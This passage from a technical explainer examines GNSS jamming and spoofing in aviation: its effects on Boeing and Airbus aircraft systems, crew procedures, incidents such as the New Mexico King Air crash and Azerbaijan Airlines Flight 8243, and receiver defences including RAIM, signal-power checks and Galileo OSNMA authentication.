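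*GNSS Interference on Airbus A/C* (Egorov and Favarel, 2024) describes the opposite fault, a "latched" rejection of GPS data, and lists a planned software correction for permanent rejection on the A350. An inertial unit with this fault presumably keeps rejecting GPS data after the real signals return.

The unit's separate, purely inertial position leaves out the GPS term, as if K were zero, so false signals in flight cannot change it.

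The inertial reference system can still start from a wrong position, because some aircraft can take its starting position automatically from GPS while parked. Egorov and Favarel showed an example of a false alignment during cockpit preparation. In the first seven months of 2024, one control centre received reports of 281 aircraft affected by spoofing on the ground.

### The clock and the data links

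On most Boeing models, the aircraft's clock follows GPS time whenever the receiver marks that time as valid (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026, *Boeing’s Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI*). If GPS disappears, the clock may continue from its last value, so jamming does it little immediate harm, but spoofing can move it into the past or the future. IATA's *SIRM Insights* (2024) also lists clocks running backwards. Many functions use the aircraft's clock without checking it.

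Pilots and controllers exchange text messages over a data link called CPDLC, and a wrong clock affects its two versions differently. In the ATN version, the ground system compares its time with the aircraft's. It can reject messages that seem too old or from the future, and it may end the connection. The crew sees only the message that the connection has ended, not the "invalid uplink" errors that come before it.

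The other version, FANS, doesn't compare the two clocks, so messages still get through. If the controller has set up a check for delayed messages, a new message may appear with the warning "UPLINK DELAY EXCEEDED", but the crew can still answer it. On some aircraft, crews can protect both links by switching the clock to its internal time before entering the affected area.

### Terrain warnings and weather radar

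The look-ahead function of the enhanced terrain warning system can take its horizontal position from the inertial system if GPS is unavailable. However, it needs GPS altitude to calculate "geometric altitude", its own estimate of the aircraft's height above sea level.

Telling the flight management system to ignore GPS doesn't protect this function, which gets its data separately. The cargo airline UPS warned its pilots of this in December 2023, according to AIN's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Events Present Growing Danger* (2024). UPS added that false alerts could come at any time after spoofing, because the false altitude contaminates the warning system.

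The terrain warning equipment can retain some of the false position and altitude after the receiver has recovered. Suppose the remaining error makes the aircraft seem 3,000 feet lower than it is. At 36,000 feet this may have no effect, but on approach at 5,000 feet, over hills 1,500 feet high, the equipment calculates a clearance of 500 feet instead of 3,500 and issues a pull-up warning. An error in the other direction could suppress a genuine warning. False alerts also occur at cruising altitude if the false GPS altitude is low enough.

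Pilots can switch off the look-ahead function, which leaves only the basic warnings that use the radio altimeter. Cutting the computer's power at its circuit breaker may clear the false data. OPSGROUP heard that operators who did this had no further false warnings, but the evidence was anecdotal. On some aircraft, including the A330, the circuit breakers are in a bay that the crew can't reach in flight.

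False GPS data can also affect weather radar. Some models use GPS position to help remove ground echoes, and they get it from the terrain warning computer instead of the receiver. False data in that computer could therefore affect the radar even after the receiver has recovered. Crews have reported large storms directly ahead that did not appear on the display, and Egorov and Favarel list wrong weather displays on the A350 and A380. OPSGROUP cautioned that radio interference with the radar itself could also cause such failures.

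### ADS-B and the difference from jamming

ADS-B takes its position only from GPS, whereas ADS-C, which sends position reports to particular control centres, uses the flight management system's position. An aircraft can therefore report two different positions at once. Emergency locator transmitters have their own GPS receivers, and some sent spoofed positions in 2024. Rescue services could still find the true location because their satellites also calculate it from the timing and frequency of the distress signal.

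Jamming usually disables these functions and triggers a message that GPS, ADS-B or the look-ahead terrain function has failed, whereas spoofing can leave them working on wrong data. But jamming can also make a display inaccurate without blanking it. OPSGROUP found that a long loss of GPS can shift the flight-path symbol on a pilot's head-up display by up to two degrees.

### Boeing's GPS Event Monitor

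Boeing monitors these effects with software called the GPS Event Monitor, which runs in the aircraft's maintenance system. It checks the GPS receivers for seven symptoms in three classes:

- GPS loss, when the receiver tracks too few satellites or leaves navigation mode.
- Position error, when the horizontal position or altitude shifts or is invalid, or the estimated vertical error becomes large.
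- Date or time error, when either value shifts or is invalid.

The monitor sends a report when the first symptom appears, then every 20 minutes for an hour and hourly after that. It sends a final report once all symptoms have been absent for 20 minutes. The location in each report comes from an inertial position that GPS has not corrected. Airlines can also choose to send the results back to the cockpit.

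Boeing introduced the monitor on the 777 in June 2024, the 787 in April 2025 and the 737 MAX in April 2026. It has received more than 1.3 million reports from over 1,000 aircraft. Unlike ADS-B maps, these reports record the receiver's model and behaviour.

Murphy's figures cover 305,510 flights by 777s and 787s up to May 2025. The monitor recorded symptoms on 90,532 of them, or 30%. This is far above IATA's provisional 2025 figure for airlines generally, which is 57 GPS losses per 1,000 flights. But Boeing's sample contains only two long-haul types, and its monitor also counts position and time errors.

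About 92% of the affected flights recovered before landing, but recovery varied with the receiver and the symptom.

| Aircraft and receiver | GPS loss | Position error | Date or time error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 777, GLU-920 | 90% | 74% | 52% |
| 777, GLU-925 | 95% | 88% | 85% |
| 777, GLU-2100 (Phase 1) | 98% | 95% | 45% |
| 777, IMMR | 99% | 93% | 62% |
| 787, INR | 95% | 82% | 93% |

Murphy warns against using these figures to rank the receivers, because the receivers were exposed to different kinds of interference. The 787 results also cover only two months. Still, recovery from date or time errors ranged from 45% to 85% among 777s alone, so aircraft type is not enough to predict how an aircraft will respond.

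A later analysis by Thomas and colleagues, covering August 2025 to January 2026, is less reassuring. They report that 31% of flights had all three classes of symptom, but they must mean 31% of affected flights, because they call the 28% of affected flights with GPS loss alone the second-largest group. Both receivers had fully recovered by landing on only 37% of the flights with all three classes of symptom, compared with 81% of those with GPS loss alone.

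Those two groups alone imply that about a quarter of affected flights landed with at least one receiver not fully recovered, compared with 8% in the earlier data. Spoofing may have become harder to recover from, and Thomas and colleagues think it is growing more sophisticated. But the two analyses may define recovery differently, and some aircraft land inside an affected area, where even a perfect receiver might have no usable signal.

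### Boeing's three phases

Boeing calls the phases of its response Containment, Improvement and Resilience. Containment covers bulletins for crews, new maintenance instructions and the monitor. Improvement means updating the software of existing receivers, terrain warning computers and hybrid inertial units.

According to Boeing's *Recommended Best Practices in Case of GNSS Interference* (2025), these updates are meant to reduce the impact of spoofing, apparently by turning it into "denial of service". A receiver that detects a false signal would stop supplying data. The crew would still lose GPS, but they would know it, and the rest of the aircraft would react as it does to jamming.

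Resilience is the long-term phase. Boeing is reviewing how every system on the aircraft uses GPS and plans new receivers and antennas that can resist interference.

In August 2026 Murphy still listed the receiver, terrain warning and inertial updates as work in progress. Honeywell had planned to improve one of its terrain warning computers in 2026, but one of its engineers said in February 2025 that better GPS receivers were "years away" (Carey, 2025, *GPS Jamming, Spoofing Fixes Still ‘Years Away’*). The terrain warning upgrade should reject spoofed data and let the look-ahead function use other position sources, according to Honeywell's *Addressing the Jamming and Spoofing Challenge*. Once airlines install the updates, Boeing can use the monitor to check whether they work.

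### How Airbus aircraft respond

Airbus uses two arrangements for inertial and GNSS navigation. In the hybrid arrangement, the inertial system combines its data with GNSS data and supplies the resulting position to the rest of the aircraft. In the autonomous arrangement, the inertial system works alone and the aircraft receives the GNSS position separately. Both use the GNSS receiver for ADS-B, look-ahead terrain warnings and time, so an independent inertial system does not protect those functions.

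Current production aircraft give priority to the hybrid position, then to radio beacons with inertial data, and then to inertial data alone (Lapeyrade, *GNSS integrity*, 2025). Airbus receivers can lock up after interference. Egorov and Favarel reported that Airbus had found it feasible to put a circuit breaker for the receiver in the A380 cockpit, and was studying more resistant receivers and terrain warnings.

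Airbus also monitors interference through its airline data platform, Skywise, but unlike Boeing, it doesn't give recovery rates in its presentations. Azoulaï (2026) writes in *GNSS Interference* that events reported to Airbus fell from 855 in 2024 to a projected 601 in 2025. He notes that exposure had not fallen, so airlines may have reported fewer of the events. In 2025 Airbus flew a test aircraft through deliberate jamming and spoofing in Norway, and it was still analysing the results that October. The published data therefore don't show which manufacturer's aircraft cope better.

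### One flight from entry to approach

In the typical flight OPSGROUP describes, the crew prepares for interference, then encounters jamming and spoofing, and may still have problems on approach. Suppose an airliner with a hybrid inertial system is flying west along Turkey's Black Sea coast towards western Europe, and its crew expects interference at 14:00. The later times in this example are illustrative.

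- 13:15: The crew tells the flight management system to ignore GPS, turns off the hybrid inertial mode and sets the clock to internal time. The terrain warning system, weather radar and ADS-B still use GPS.
- 14:00: Jamming begins and the receiver loses the satellites. Messages report the loss of GPS, ADS-B and look-ahead terrain warnings. The aircraft navigates with radio beacons and inertial data.
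- 14:10: The receiver locks on to counterfeit signals that place the aircraft at Simferopol, near sea level and several hours in the future. The map remains correct, but the GPS symbol moves away from the aircraft's calculated position. ADS-B may report the aircraft over Crimea, and the terrain warning system may tell the crew to pull up at cruising altitude.
- 14:50: The real signals return. The crew waits for about ten minutes of normal readings before allowing the flight management system to use GPS again. ADS-B recovers, but the terrain warning computer still holds a false altitude.
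- 16:00: New satellites have risen. If the receiver still has false orbital data for them, its position starts to jump, although it has looked healthy for an hour.
- 17:00: The aircraft descends towards its destination. The crew has chosen an ILS approach, which doesn't need GPS. The false altitude makes nearby hills seem too close, and the terrain warning system tells the crew to pull up.

After landing, the crew should record the spoofing in the technical log so that engineers reset the receiver. IFALPA warns that the effects may otherwise reappear on the aircraft's next flight.

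## Crews, incidents and accidents under interference

Because crews can protect only some of the aircraft's systems from false signals, much of the advice they get is about preparation. In 2024, OPSGROUP gathered detailed steps from pilots and manufacturers for use alongside each airline's own procedures.

### Before, during and after spoofing

Before departure, the pilots check a live map of spoofing. They agree on where they expect to enter and leave the affected area, which ground beacons they can use there, and what they would do if an engine failed or the cabin lost pressure. They also set a wristwatch, because the aircraft's clock may go wrong. At an airport inside a spoofed area, such as Larnaca or Beirut, they enter the inertial system's starting position by hand.

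About 45 minutes or 300 nautical miles before the affected area, crews change the navigation and clock settings. They may decline shortcuts from controllers, since a shortcut may take the aircraft off an airway that follows ground beacons. A handheld GPS receiver placed low in the cockpit can help reveal spoofing, because the airframe shields it from transmitters near the horizon while it can still pick up satellites high overhead.

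Once spoofing starts, pilots can switch the autopilot to heading mode, which holds a compass direction instead of following the calculated position. That keeps the aircraft roughly on track while they work out which sources to trust. They report the spoofing and their position to the controller, and ask for headings if they need them. OPSGROUP advises basing reminders to restore the normal settings on location instead of time.

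After interference, crews check each system, tell controllers what still isn't working, and avoid approaches that need GPS, even if the receiver seems to be working. An aircraft about to cross the Atlantic without GPS or a data link needs more space around it, so controllers may give it a lower altitude. At one oceanic control centre, the share of traffic with GPS failures rose from 1% in January 2024 to 3% that June.

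In its guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2023) asked airlines to include spoofing in regular ground training and to have crews report it promptly. A year later, OPSGROUP found that very few operators had adequate simulator sessions. Most guidance reached pilots as company memos, some of them wrong, and some crews were inventing their own procedures.

### Learning to distrust a terrain warning

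Airlines train pilots to respond to a terrain warning immediately, because a crew in cloud may hit the ground while deciding whether the warning is real. Spoofing can leave a false altitude in the warning computer, so many crews now hear warnings when no terrain is nearby.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose crews get a genuine terrain warning once in 100,000 flights, but a false one once in 100 flights through a spoofed area. On those flights, about one warning in 1,000 is genuine. A genuine look-ahead warning sounds the same as a false one, and a pilot who has heard several false ones will reasonably expect the next to be false too.

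OPSGROUP reported that crews were already reacting late, and feared they would also begin to doubt the basic warnings, which spoofing does not affect. It advises crews to review the difference between these and the warnings spoofing can affect before the approach, and to obey every basic warning without delay. The advice is sound, but it requires pilots to tell the two kinds apart within seconds, possibly in cloud and close to the ground.

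Obeying a false warning can be dangerous too. An airliner at cruising altitude has little spare thrust, so it loses speed if the pilots pull up sharply, and some crews reported their speed falling rapidly into the red. On approach, a sudden climb can take the aircraft towards traffic above it when TCAS may not issue its own instructions. If the crew flies the same approach again, the false warning is likely to recur.

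The workgroup proposed letting pilots take perhaps five seconds to judge the situation before responding to a warning. The delay adds almost no risk at cruising altitude, far above any mountain. But on approach at 140 knots, the aircraft travels 360 metres in five seconds, which could use up much of the safety margin if the warning is real.

OPSGROUP also surveyed 1,997 people, 96% of them pilots. About 70% rated their concern about the effect of spoofing on flight safety as very high or extreme, and 91% rated it moderate or higher. But the respondents chose to take part, and pilots who had encountered spoofing or were worried about it had more reason to answer. About 74% of respondents had encountered it, and OPSGROUP cautioned that this figure does not apply to flight crews in general. The survey is good evidence that many experienced pilots were alarmed, but it can't show how common that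 alarm was or how often flights were in danger. OPSGROUP asked about unsafe situations but did not publish the answers.

### Incidents without a crash

On 15 September 2023, an Embraer Legacy 650 business jet flying from Europe to Dubai nearly entered Iranian airspace without clearance. Aviation Week's *The Serious Threat Of GPS Spoofing* gives the date and places the aircraft on UM688, an airway through Iraq near the Iranian border. According to AIN's *Increasing Fake GPS Signals Near Iran Prompt FAA Alert* (2023), the crew lost GPS on the aircraft and both their iPads, and then the inertial system failed. They realised something was wrong when the autopilot began turning left and right. When they asked a controller for headings, they learned they were 80 nautical miles (148 km) off track.

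The Legacy's crew gave this account through OPSGROUP. The main danger was that the jet might be mistaken for a threat, because Iran has two large missile bases just across the border. The crew of another business jet, a Challenger 604, reported a similar error north of Baghdad and needed headings from controllers all the way to Doha.

Controllers have prevented many such errors from becoming worse. One control centre told OPSGROUP that it received 2,021 reports of interference in the first seven months of 2024. In 382 cases, or 19%, the aircraft could no longer navigate on its own and needed headings from controllers. There were also 36 reports of terrain warnings and eight of climbs made without coordinating with controllers. These figures include only the cases that controllers reported, and a single centre may not be typical.

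Other incidents happened close to the ground. The Wall Street Journal (2024) reported that a Boeing 787 broke off two landings in July 2024, one at 50 feet above the ground, after the loss of GPS caused a series of instrument problems. During the interference at Dallas in October 2022, an aircraft on final approach came too close to another, in a minor breach of separation rules. OPSGROUP received several reports of crews nearly landing on the wrong parallel runway because their map had shifted.

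Interference can also stop airline service to an airport. In 2024 Finnair suspended its flights to Tartu, Estonia, because the approaches there relied on GPS and interference had forced aircraft to turn back. The aircraft that turned back were safe because their crews knew they had lost GPS and could land elsewhere.

### The King Air in New Mexico

Just after midnight on 14 May 2026, a Beech King Air C90 air ambulance hit a mountain near Ruidoso, New Mexico, killing two pilots and two nurses. The US military was jamming GPS in the area at the time. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, has not determined the cause. The sequence of events below comes from the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026).

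| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:52 | The aircraft leaves Roswell to collect a patient in Ruidoso. |
| 23:58 | Its recorded ADS-B reports drop from one every 2–3 seconds to about one a minute. |
| 00:00 | A controller tells the crew they are 1,000 feet too high. The pilot reports losing GPS and asks for a heading. |
| 00:01 | The controller asks a supervisor to get the jamming stopped, and turns the aircraft north. The crew asks for the ILS approach because GPS is unavailable. |
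| 00:05 | The supervisor asks the military to stop jamming. |
| 00:07 | ADS-B reports return to normal. |
| 00:08 | About 31 miles from the airport, the crew reports "a visual on Ruidoso". The controller clears them for a visual approach, and they turn left towards the airport. |
| 00:10 | The supervisor tells the military that it can resume jamming. ADS-B reports become sparse again, and the aircraft starts to descend. |
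| 00:14 | The aircraft stops descending at about 9,400 feet and begins to climb. |
| 00:15 | It hits the mountain at about 9,950 feet. |

The night was clear but moonless, and the Capitan Mountains, which rise to 10,201 feet, stood between the aircraft and the airport. The controller had planned to turn the aircraft right and line it up for the ILS. On a visual approach, the pilots were responsible for avoiding terrain.

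John Cox, a retired airline pilot, doubted that jamming alone could explain the crash. "The loss of GPS should not result in the loss of an airplane," he said in ABC News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (2026). The crew had an official notice of the jamming, a controller giving them headings and an airport with an ILS. They also chose the visual approach about half a minute after ADS-B returned to normal, when GPS was probably working again.

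Cox also asked why anyone who could see the runway would fly into the mountain. But the crew had reported seeing the town of Ruidoso, and they could have seen its lights without seeing the dark ridge in between.

There are also reasons to think the jamming mattered. The crew had first asked for the GPS approach, and according to AOPA's *GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain*, both instrument approaches pass just south of the mountains. After GPS failed, the aircraft flew about 20 nautical miles north, so the ridge was in its way when it turned towards the airport. Rep. Vasquez's office argues in *Rep. Vasquez Demands DOT and DOD Briefing Following Preliminary Report* that the jamming also forced the pilot to handle a rapid series of radio messages while flying. The NTSB's summary of the communications includes no message telling the crew that the jamming had stopped or was about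 to resume.

The backup was weaker than it looked because the airport's automated weather broadcast was out of service and neither instrument approach was authorised without a local altimeter setting. The crew had less than an hour between the call and take-off to notice this and plan around it. The jamming might also have disabled any look-ahead terrain warnings during the final descent, but the preliminary report doesn't mention whether the aircraft had such equipment. In the last 40 seconds, the aircraft climbed at an average of only about 620 feet per minute. The pilots may have seen the ridge or heard a warning, but the NTSB has not said why they climbed.

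A separate tracker on board recorded GPS data throughout the flight, so the jamming did not disable every receiver. The tracker's altitudes were generally about 600 feet higher than those in the ADS-B data. Warm air is a likelier explanation than the jamming, to which AOPA linked the difference. ADS-B normally reports altitude based on air pressure, and this altitude is about 4% too low for every 10 °C the air is above the standard temperature. Roswell was about 11 °C above standard, enough to account for roughly 500 feet of the difference at 12,000 feet.

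Todd Humphreys, who led the earlier spoofing demonstrations in Texas, thinks the jamming linked to the New Mexico plane crash was probably "cover jamming". In UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026), he explains that the Army surrounds its spoofing tests with jamming so that civil aircraft lose GPS instead of following a false signal. The Army declined to comment, citing the investigation, according to KVIA's *Military GPS jamming linked to deadly plane crash in Capitan Mountains area* (2026).

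The laboratory also calls this the first report in which the NTSB has found jamming to be a factor, but the NTSB has so far established only that jamming was taking place and that the crew reported losing GPS. Its final report is due in 2027.

### Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243

On 25 December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines Embraer 190 flying from Baku to Grozny, in southern Russia, lost GPS and was later hit by fragments, apparently from a warhead. It crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board.

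Flightradar24's *Azerbaijan Airlines E190 crashes near Aktau* shows valid positions until 04:25 UTC, then none until 04:37, when apparently false ones began. At about that time, the crew reported losing both GPS systems. They could not fly the planned area navigation approach, so they used a non-directional beacon, which gives a bearing but no vertical guidance. They broke off two approaches in poor visibility, at 04:53 and 05:11, and decided to return to Baku.

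At 05:13, as the aircraft climbed through 3,500 feet, the cockpit recorder recorded a loud bang, then another one 25 seconds later. All three hydraulic systems lost pressure and the main control surfaces stopped responding. The crew steered across the Caspian Sea using engine thrust and crashed while trying to land at Aktau, 74 minutes after the first bang.

Kazakhstan's investigation commission published the latest official findings in an interim statement on 25 December 2025. It concluded that fragments from a warhead had presumably damaged the aircraft, but could not establish whose warhead it was. The two GPS units had been examined and the data was still being analysed. Russian president Vladimir Putin had apologised that the incident took place in Russian airspace, where air defences were repelling a Ukrainian drone raid, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Unlawful Interference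 Embraer ERJ-190AR 4K-AZ65, Wednesday 25 December 2024*. Russia and Azerbaijan agreed on compensation in April 2026 (Петрова, 2026, *Россия и Азербайджан договорились о компенсациях за крушение самолета AZAL*).

Jamming may have kept the aircraft in a dangerous place for longer, although it could not have caused the hydraulic damage that brought the aircraft down. If the first approach had succeeded, the aircraft would have been on the ground about 20 minutes before the first bang. The controllers' federation, IFATCA, argues in *The dangers of GNSS interference* that interference set the chain of events in motion. Experts quoted by the Russian state news agency TASS put more weight on the crew's handling of the beacon approaches, since the weather was within the limits for landing. Both could be right, because the crew needed the beacon only after losing GPS.

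The interference also signaled a different danger, since forces that jam GPS to stop drones may be firing at them in the same airspace. The investigators' preliminary report advised authorities and airlines to assess the risks of flying to regions with known GPS losses, according to TASS's *Kazakhstan advises assessing risks of flights*. That advice would have been more useful to Flight 8243 than any navigation backup.

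### How much risk the record shows

John Franklin of EASA wrote in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* (2026) that under interference "the aircraft itself remains fully controllable" and that aviation is not becoming unsafe, although crews face more work and uncertainty. OPSGROUP feared that spoofing would undo decades of progress against controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. These views are compatible because an aircraft in such an accident is, by definition, still controllable.

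No airliner is known to have hit terrain because of spoofing, which gives some support to EASA's calmer view. At the summer 2024 rate of about 1,300 spoofed flights a day, roughly 950,000 flights would be spoofed in two years. If each flight has an accident probability p, the chance of no accidents in n flights is about e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when p is 3/n, or about three accidents per million flights. Airlines normally have about one fatal accident in several million flights, so the record so far rules out a very large risk, but spoofing could still make a flight several times more dangerous than usual.

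The incidents suggest that most flights stay safe because crews or controllers can detect the error by other means, such as radar, a working ILS or a clear view of the ground. The risk is probably greatest for flights that lack several of these, especially at night or in cloud near mountains. Small operators' flights to remote airports are more likely to lack them than airliners flying to major airports, so the airlines' good record is weak evidence that those smaller flights are safe.

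## Detecting and authenticating satellite signals in the receiver

Crews have to work out which instruments to trust because receivers pass on false positions as valid. A better receiver could reject false signals by looking for physical signs that they didn't come from a satellite, or by checking a cryptographic code within the signal. RAIM, the integrity check in today's airliners, does neither.

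### Why RAIM misses consistent counterfeits

Suppose a receiver tracks three satellites, one low in the east, one overhead and one low in the west, and needs to find only its east–west position and its clock error. If it is x metres further east than expected and its clock error adds e metres to every distance, the three measured distances change by e − x, e and e + x. Whatever the values of x and e, these changes satisfy

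east + west − 2 × overhead = 0

If a fault makes the eastern distance 100 metres too long, the sum is 100 metres instead of zero, and the receiver flags an error. The spoofer in the earlier example moves the position 100 metres east by changing the distances by −100, 0 and +100 metres, so the sum stays at zero.

A receiver solves for four unknowns, its three position coordinates and its clock error, so signals from eight satellites leave four independent consistency checks. Counterfeit signals that agree with each other pass them all. Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) can help when a spoofer replaces only some of the signals, because the counterfeit distances disagree with the genuine ones. But if most of the signals are counterfeit, RAIM may exclude the genuine ones as faulty.

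### Power and signal strength

Other defences measure physical properties of the signal. *GNSS Spoofing and Detection*, by Psiaki and Humphreys, includes a matrix of which defences work against which attacks.

The simplest property to measure is total received power. A receiver's automatic gain control turns down the amplifier when more power arrives. Jamming lowers both the gain and each satellite's signal-to-noise ratio. If the gain falls but the ratios stay normal or rise, the extra power may come from counterfeit signals. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Receiver Guidelines* (2024) suggest this comparison.

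Monitoring total received power works best against a crude spoofer. With ten satellite signals at the guaranteed GPS strength of −128.5 dBm each and receiver noise of −111 dBm, ten counterfeits, each 10 dB stronger than the real signals, would raise the total power by about 4 dB. Counterfeits only 3 dB stronger would raise it by about 1 dB, which a nearby electronic device could also do. Curran, Morrison and O'Driscoll warned in *(In)Feasibility of Multi-Frequency Spoofing* that a careful attacker could control the power fairly closely, and that an alarm based on power alone might go off too often.

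A receiver can also look for a second copy of a satellite's signal, a method Rothmaier (2021) calls well established. The genuine signal usually still reaches the antenna during spoofing, so the receiver may find two peaks instead of one. The method fails if the counterfeit drowns out the genuine signal or overlaps it almost exactly, as at the start of a covert takeover.

### Tilting the antenna

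An antenna is more sensitive in some directions than others, so when an aircraft banks, signals from satellites on one side should become stronger and those from the other side weaker. Counterfeit signals from a single transmitter should all change together.

Li, Villa and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on the ground in *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations*. They used foam blocks to hold the equipment flat or tilted 45 degrees to either side, and recorded each satellite's signal-to-noise ratio every five seconds for a minute in each position. They ran the test under a clear sky, with 12 to 14 satellites in view on average, and again with a signal simulator in a shielded enclosure.

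Under the open sky, a satellite's ratio typically varied by 4 to 6 dB between positions, and by 10 to 15 dB for some satellites. With the simulator, it varied by about 0.5 to 1.5 dB and rarely by more than 3 dB.

The set-up may account for much of this clear difference. The paper states that the simulator fed the receiver through a cable. If so, the counterfeits never passed through the antenna, and tilting it could hardly have affected them. But the paper also attributes the strongest readings to the flat antenna facing the spoofer, which would require a radio transmission. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how an aircraft's antenna would receive signals from a distant transmitter on the ground.

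Li and colleagues did not report detection or false-alarm rates, and they tested fixed positions instead of continuous movement. Airliners also rarely bank more than about 30 degrees and are level for most of a flight. The team suggested comparing two antennas on different parts of the fuselage but has not tested this yet.

### Direction of arrival

An array of several antenna elements can measure direction without any manoeuvre. A signal reaches one element slightly before another, which produces a phase difference of

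φ = 360° × (d/λ) × cos θ

where d is the distance between the elements, λ is the wavelength (19 cm for the main GPS signal) and θ is the angle between the signal's direction and the line joining the elements. If they are 9.5 cm apart, a satellite at right angles to that line gives a phase difference of 0°, one at 60° gives 90°, and one directly along the line gives 180°.

Real satellites are spread across the sky, so the phase difference between two antennas varies from one satellite's signal to another, whereas counterfeits of different satellites sent from one transmitter all have the same difference. Checking for this doesn't depend on what the signals contain, so it also works against replayed signals. An attacker could use several transmitters in different directions, but some would have to be above the airliner to imitate satellites high in the sky.

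### Comparing GNSS with inertial sensors

Counterfeit signals cannot affect a purely inertial position in flight, which makes it a useful check on GNSS. An inertial system allowed to drift 2 nautical miles (3.7 km) an hour should be no more than 37 km wrong even after ten hours without correction, so a sudden 150 km jump in the GNSS position would be obviously false.

A slow drift in the false position is much harder to detect. The inertial system's permitted error grows by two nautical miles an hour, or 1.03 metres per second. If a spoofer moves the false position away from the true one at 1 metre per second, it will be 3.6 km wrong after an hour. The permitted error is 3.7 km by then, so the disagreement could be ordinary inertial drift.

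A faster false drift can also go undetected if the inertial system has been running uncorrected for some time. After three hours, its permitted error is 11.1 km. If a spoofer then starts a drift of 3 metres per second, the disagreement between the inertial and GNSS positions takes 94 minutes to exceed the limit, by which time the GNSS position is 17 km wrong. Most inertial units drift less than permitted, so a check based on the unit's recent performance could be stricter.

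Liu and Papadimitratos (2025) also warn in *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* that gradual deviations can remain almost undetectable for some time. Their method adds positions from Wi-Fi and mobile networks, which are less precise but do not drift. In tests that included Android phones exposed to real attacks, its detection rate was up to three times that of the methods they compared it with, and its false-alarm rate was low. An airliner at cruising altitude cannot rely on those networks, but DME stations could provide a similar check when the aircraft is in range.

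A simple inertial check should still catch the large jumps that airliners encounter today. The slow drift matters more if someone starts targeting individual aircraft. Once the receiver has rejected GNSS, the aircraft needs another way to navigate.

### How Galileo authenticates its data

Galileo's Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) lets a receiver check that orbit and clock data came from Galileo. It relies on a chain of keys. The operators start with a secret key and repeatedly apply a one-way function H, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse:

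Kₙ₋₁ = H(Kₙ)

The last key they calculate, K₀, is the root key, which they sign digitally. The satellites then release the other keys in reverse order, starting with K₁. A receiver can check K₅ by confirming that H(K₅) equals K₄, but nobody can use K₅ to work out K₆.

The process has five steps:

1. The receiver checks the signature on the root key, using a public key it already trusts.
2. A satellite broadcasts its orbit and clock data, together with a short code called a tag. The operators calculated the tag from the data and a key that is still secret.
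3. Thirty seconds later, the satellites begin to broadcast that key.
4. The receiver applies H to the key until it reaches one it has already verified.
5. The receiver calculates the tag for itself. If it matches the one from the satellite, the data is authentic.

Delaying the key's release avoids a problem with shared keys for ADS-B, where any receiver that could check a code could also forge one. A Galileo receiver can forge a tag too, but only after the key is public, when the forged tag is too late to be accepted. *Improving Galileo OSNMA Time To First Authenticated Fix* (2024) explains that this protection works only if the receiver can confirm that the data and tag arrived before the key's release. The European Union guidelines therefore require a clock accurate to within 15 seconds. A receiver whose clock is accurate only to within 165 seconds is limited to the "slow" tags, whose keys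 come five minutes later than usual.

Not every satellite transmits tags, but those that do can also authenticate data from the others. In *OSNMA*, Pirsiavash, Broumandan and Kennedy tested a prototype on a roof in Calgary for 24 hours and found the service available 99.87% of the time. Availability fell below 79% among tall buildings downtown. Aircraft in flight have a view of the sky more like the rooftop's.

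### What Galileo's authentication leaves open

Pirsiavash and colleagues also tested their receiver at a 2023 field trial in Norway, where the organisers broadcast jamming and spoofing signals. OSNMA raised an alert whenever the spoofers invented navigation data or altered the authentication bits. But when the spoofers retransmitted genuine signals, OSNMA marked the data as authentic while the receiver calculated a false position. OSNMA was working as designed, because the data was genuine and only the signals' arrival times were wrong.

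A replayed signal always arrives late, which can reveal it. If the replayer is 30 km from the aircraft, the signals arrive at least 100 microseconds late, and the receiver's clock error appears to jump by that amount. A receiver that was already tracking the real signals could detect the jump. However, if the spoofer first jams the receiver for 100 seconds, a clock with an error of one part in a million could drift by 100 microseconds in that time, making the jump hard to distinguish from ordinary drift.

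*Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025) describes attacks that first shift the receiver's reference time. If the shifted time matches that of an old recording, the receiver can accept the recording as current. An attacker can even forge new data, since the old keys are public. Fernandez Hernandez (2025), in *Galileo OSNMA*, notes that a receiver needs an outside time source to rule out a replay of the whole signal.

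An airliner's main clock is a poor choice for authenticating signals with TESLA if it follows GPS time. *Time Synchronization of TESLA-enabled GNSS Receivers* (2024) suggests that aircraft could use stable onboard clocks and check them during maintenance. A clock with an error of one part in a million would take about 174 days to drift 15 seconds, so it wouldn't need frequent checks.

Even with these limits, authentication could prevent one of the longest-lasting effects of spoofing on airliners, false orbit data that stays in memory after the real signals return. At present it would protect only Galileo's orbit data, but most of the problem involves GPS. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) reports plans to authenticate GPS navigation data through Galileo.

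### Augmentation messages, ranging signals and Chimera

Aircraft also use satellite-based augmentation systems (SBAS), such as WAAS in North America, which broadcast corrections and integrity warnings for GPS. Inside GNSS's *What Simple Measures Can Be Taken to Limit the Potential Impact* explains that a spoofer can forge these corrections by imitating only one signal. The forged corrections can shift the calculated position without changing the calculated velocity, so comparing GNSS and inertial velocities would not reveal the error.

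According to *TESLA Update for GNSS SBAS Authentication* (Moskowitz and Canetti, 2025), the planned protection for SBAS uses the same kind of delayed keys as Galileo. It would stop forged corrections but would not authenticate the GPS signals themselves.

To authenticate the distance measurement, the satellite has to put something unpredictable into the ranging code. Galileo's Signal Authentication Service does this by encrypting a signal on a third frequency, E6. Users download encrypted pieces of the code, unlock them later with OSNMA keys, and use them to make the measurement. Chimera, the US plan for GPS, is meant to authenticate orbit data and distance together, according to the US Air Force's research laboratory (AFRL, 2019). With either scheme, a spoofer could no longer generate the code in advance, but could still receive the real signal and retransmit it quickly.

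| Scheme | What it authenticates | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Galileo OSNMA | Orbit and clock data | In service since 24 July 2025; draft aviation standards approved by an ICAO panel |
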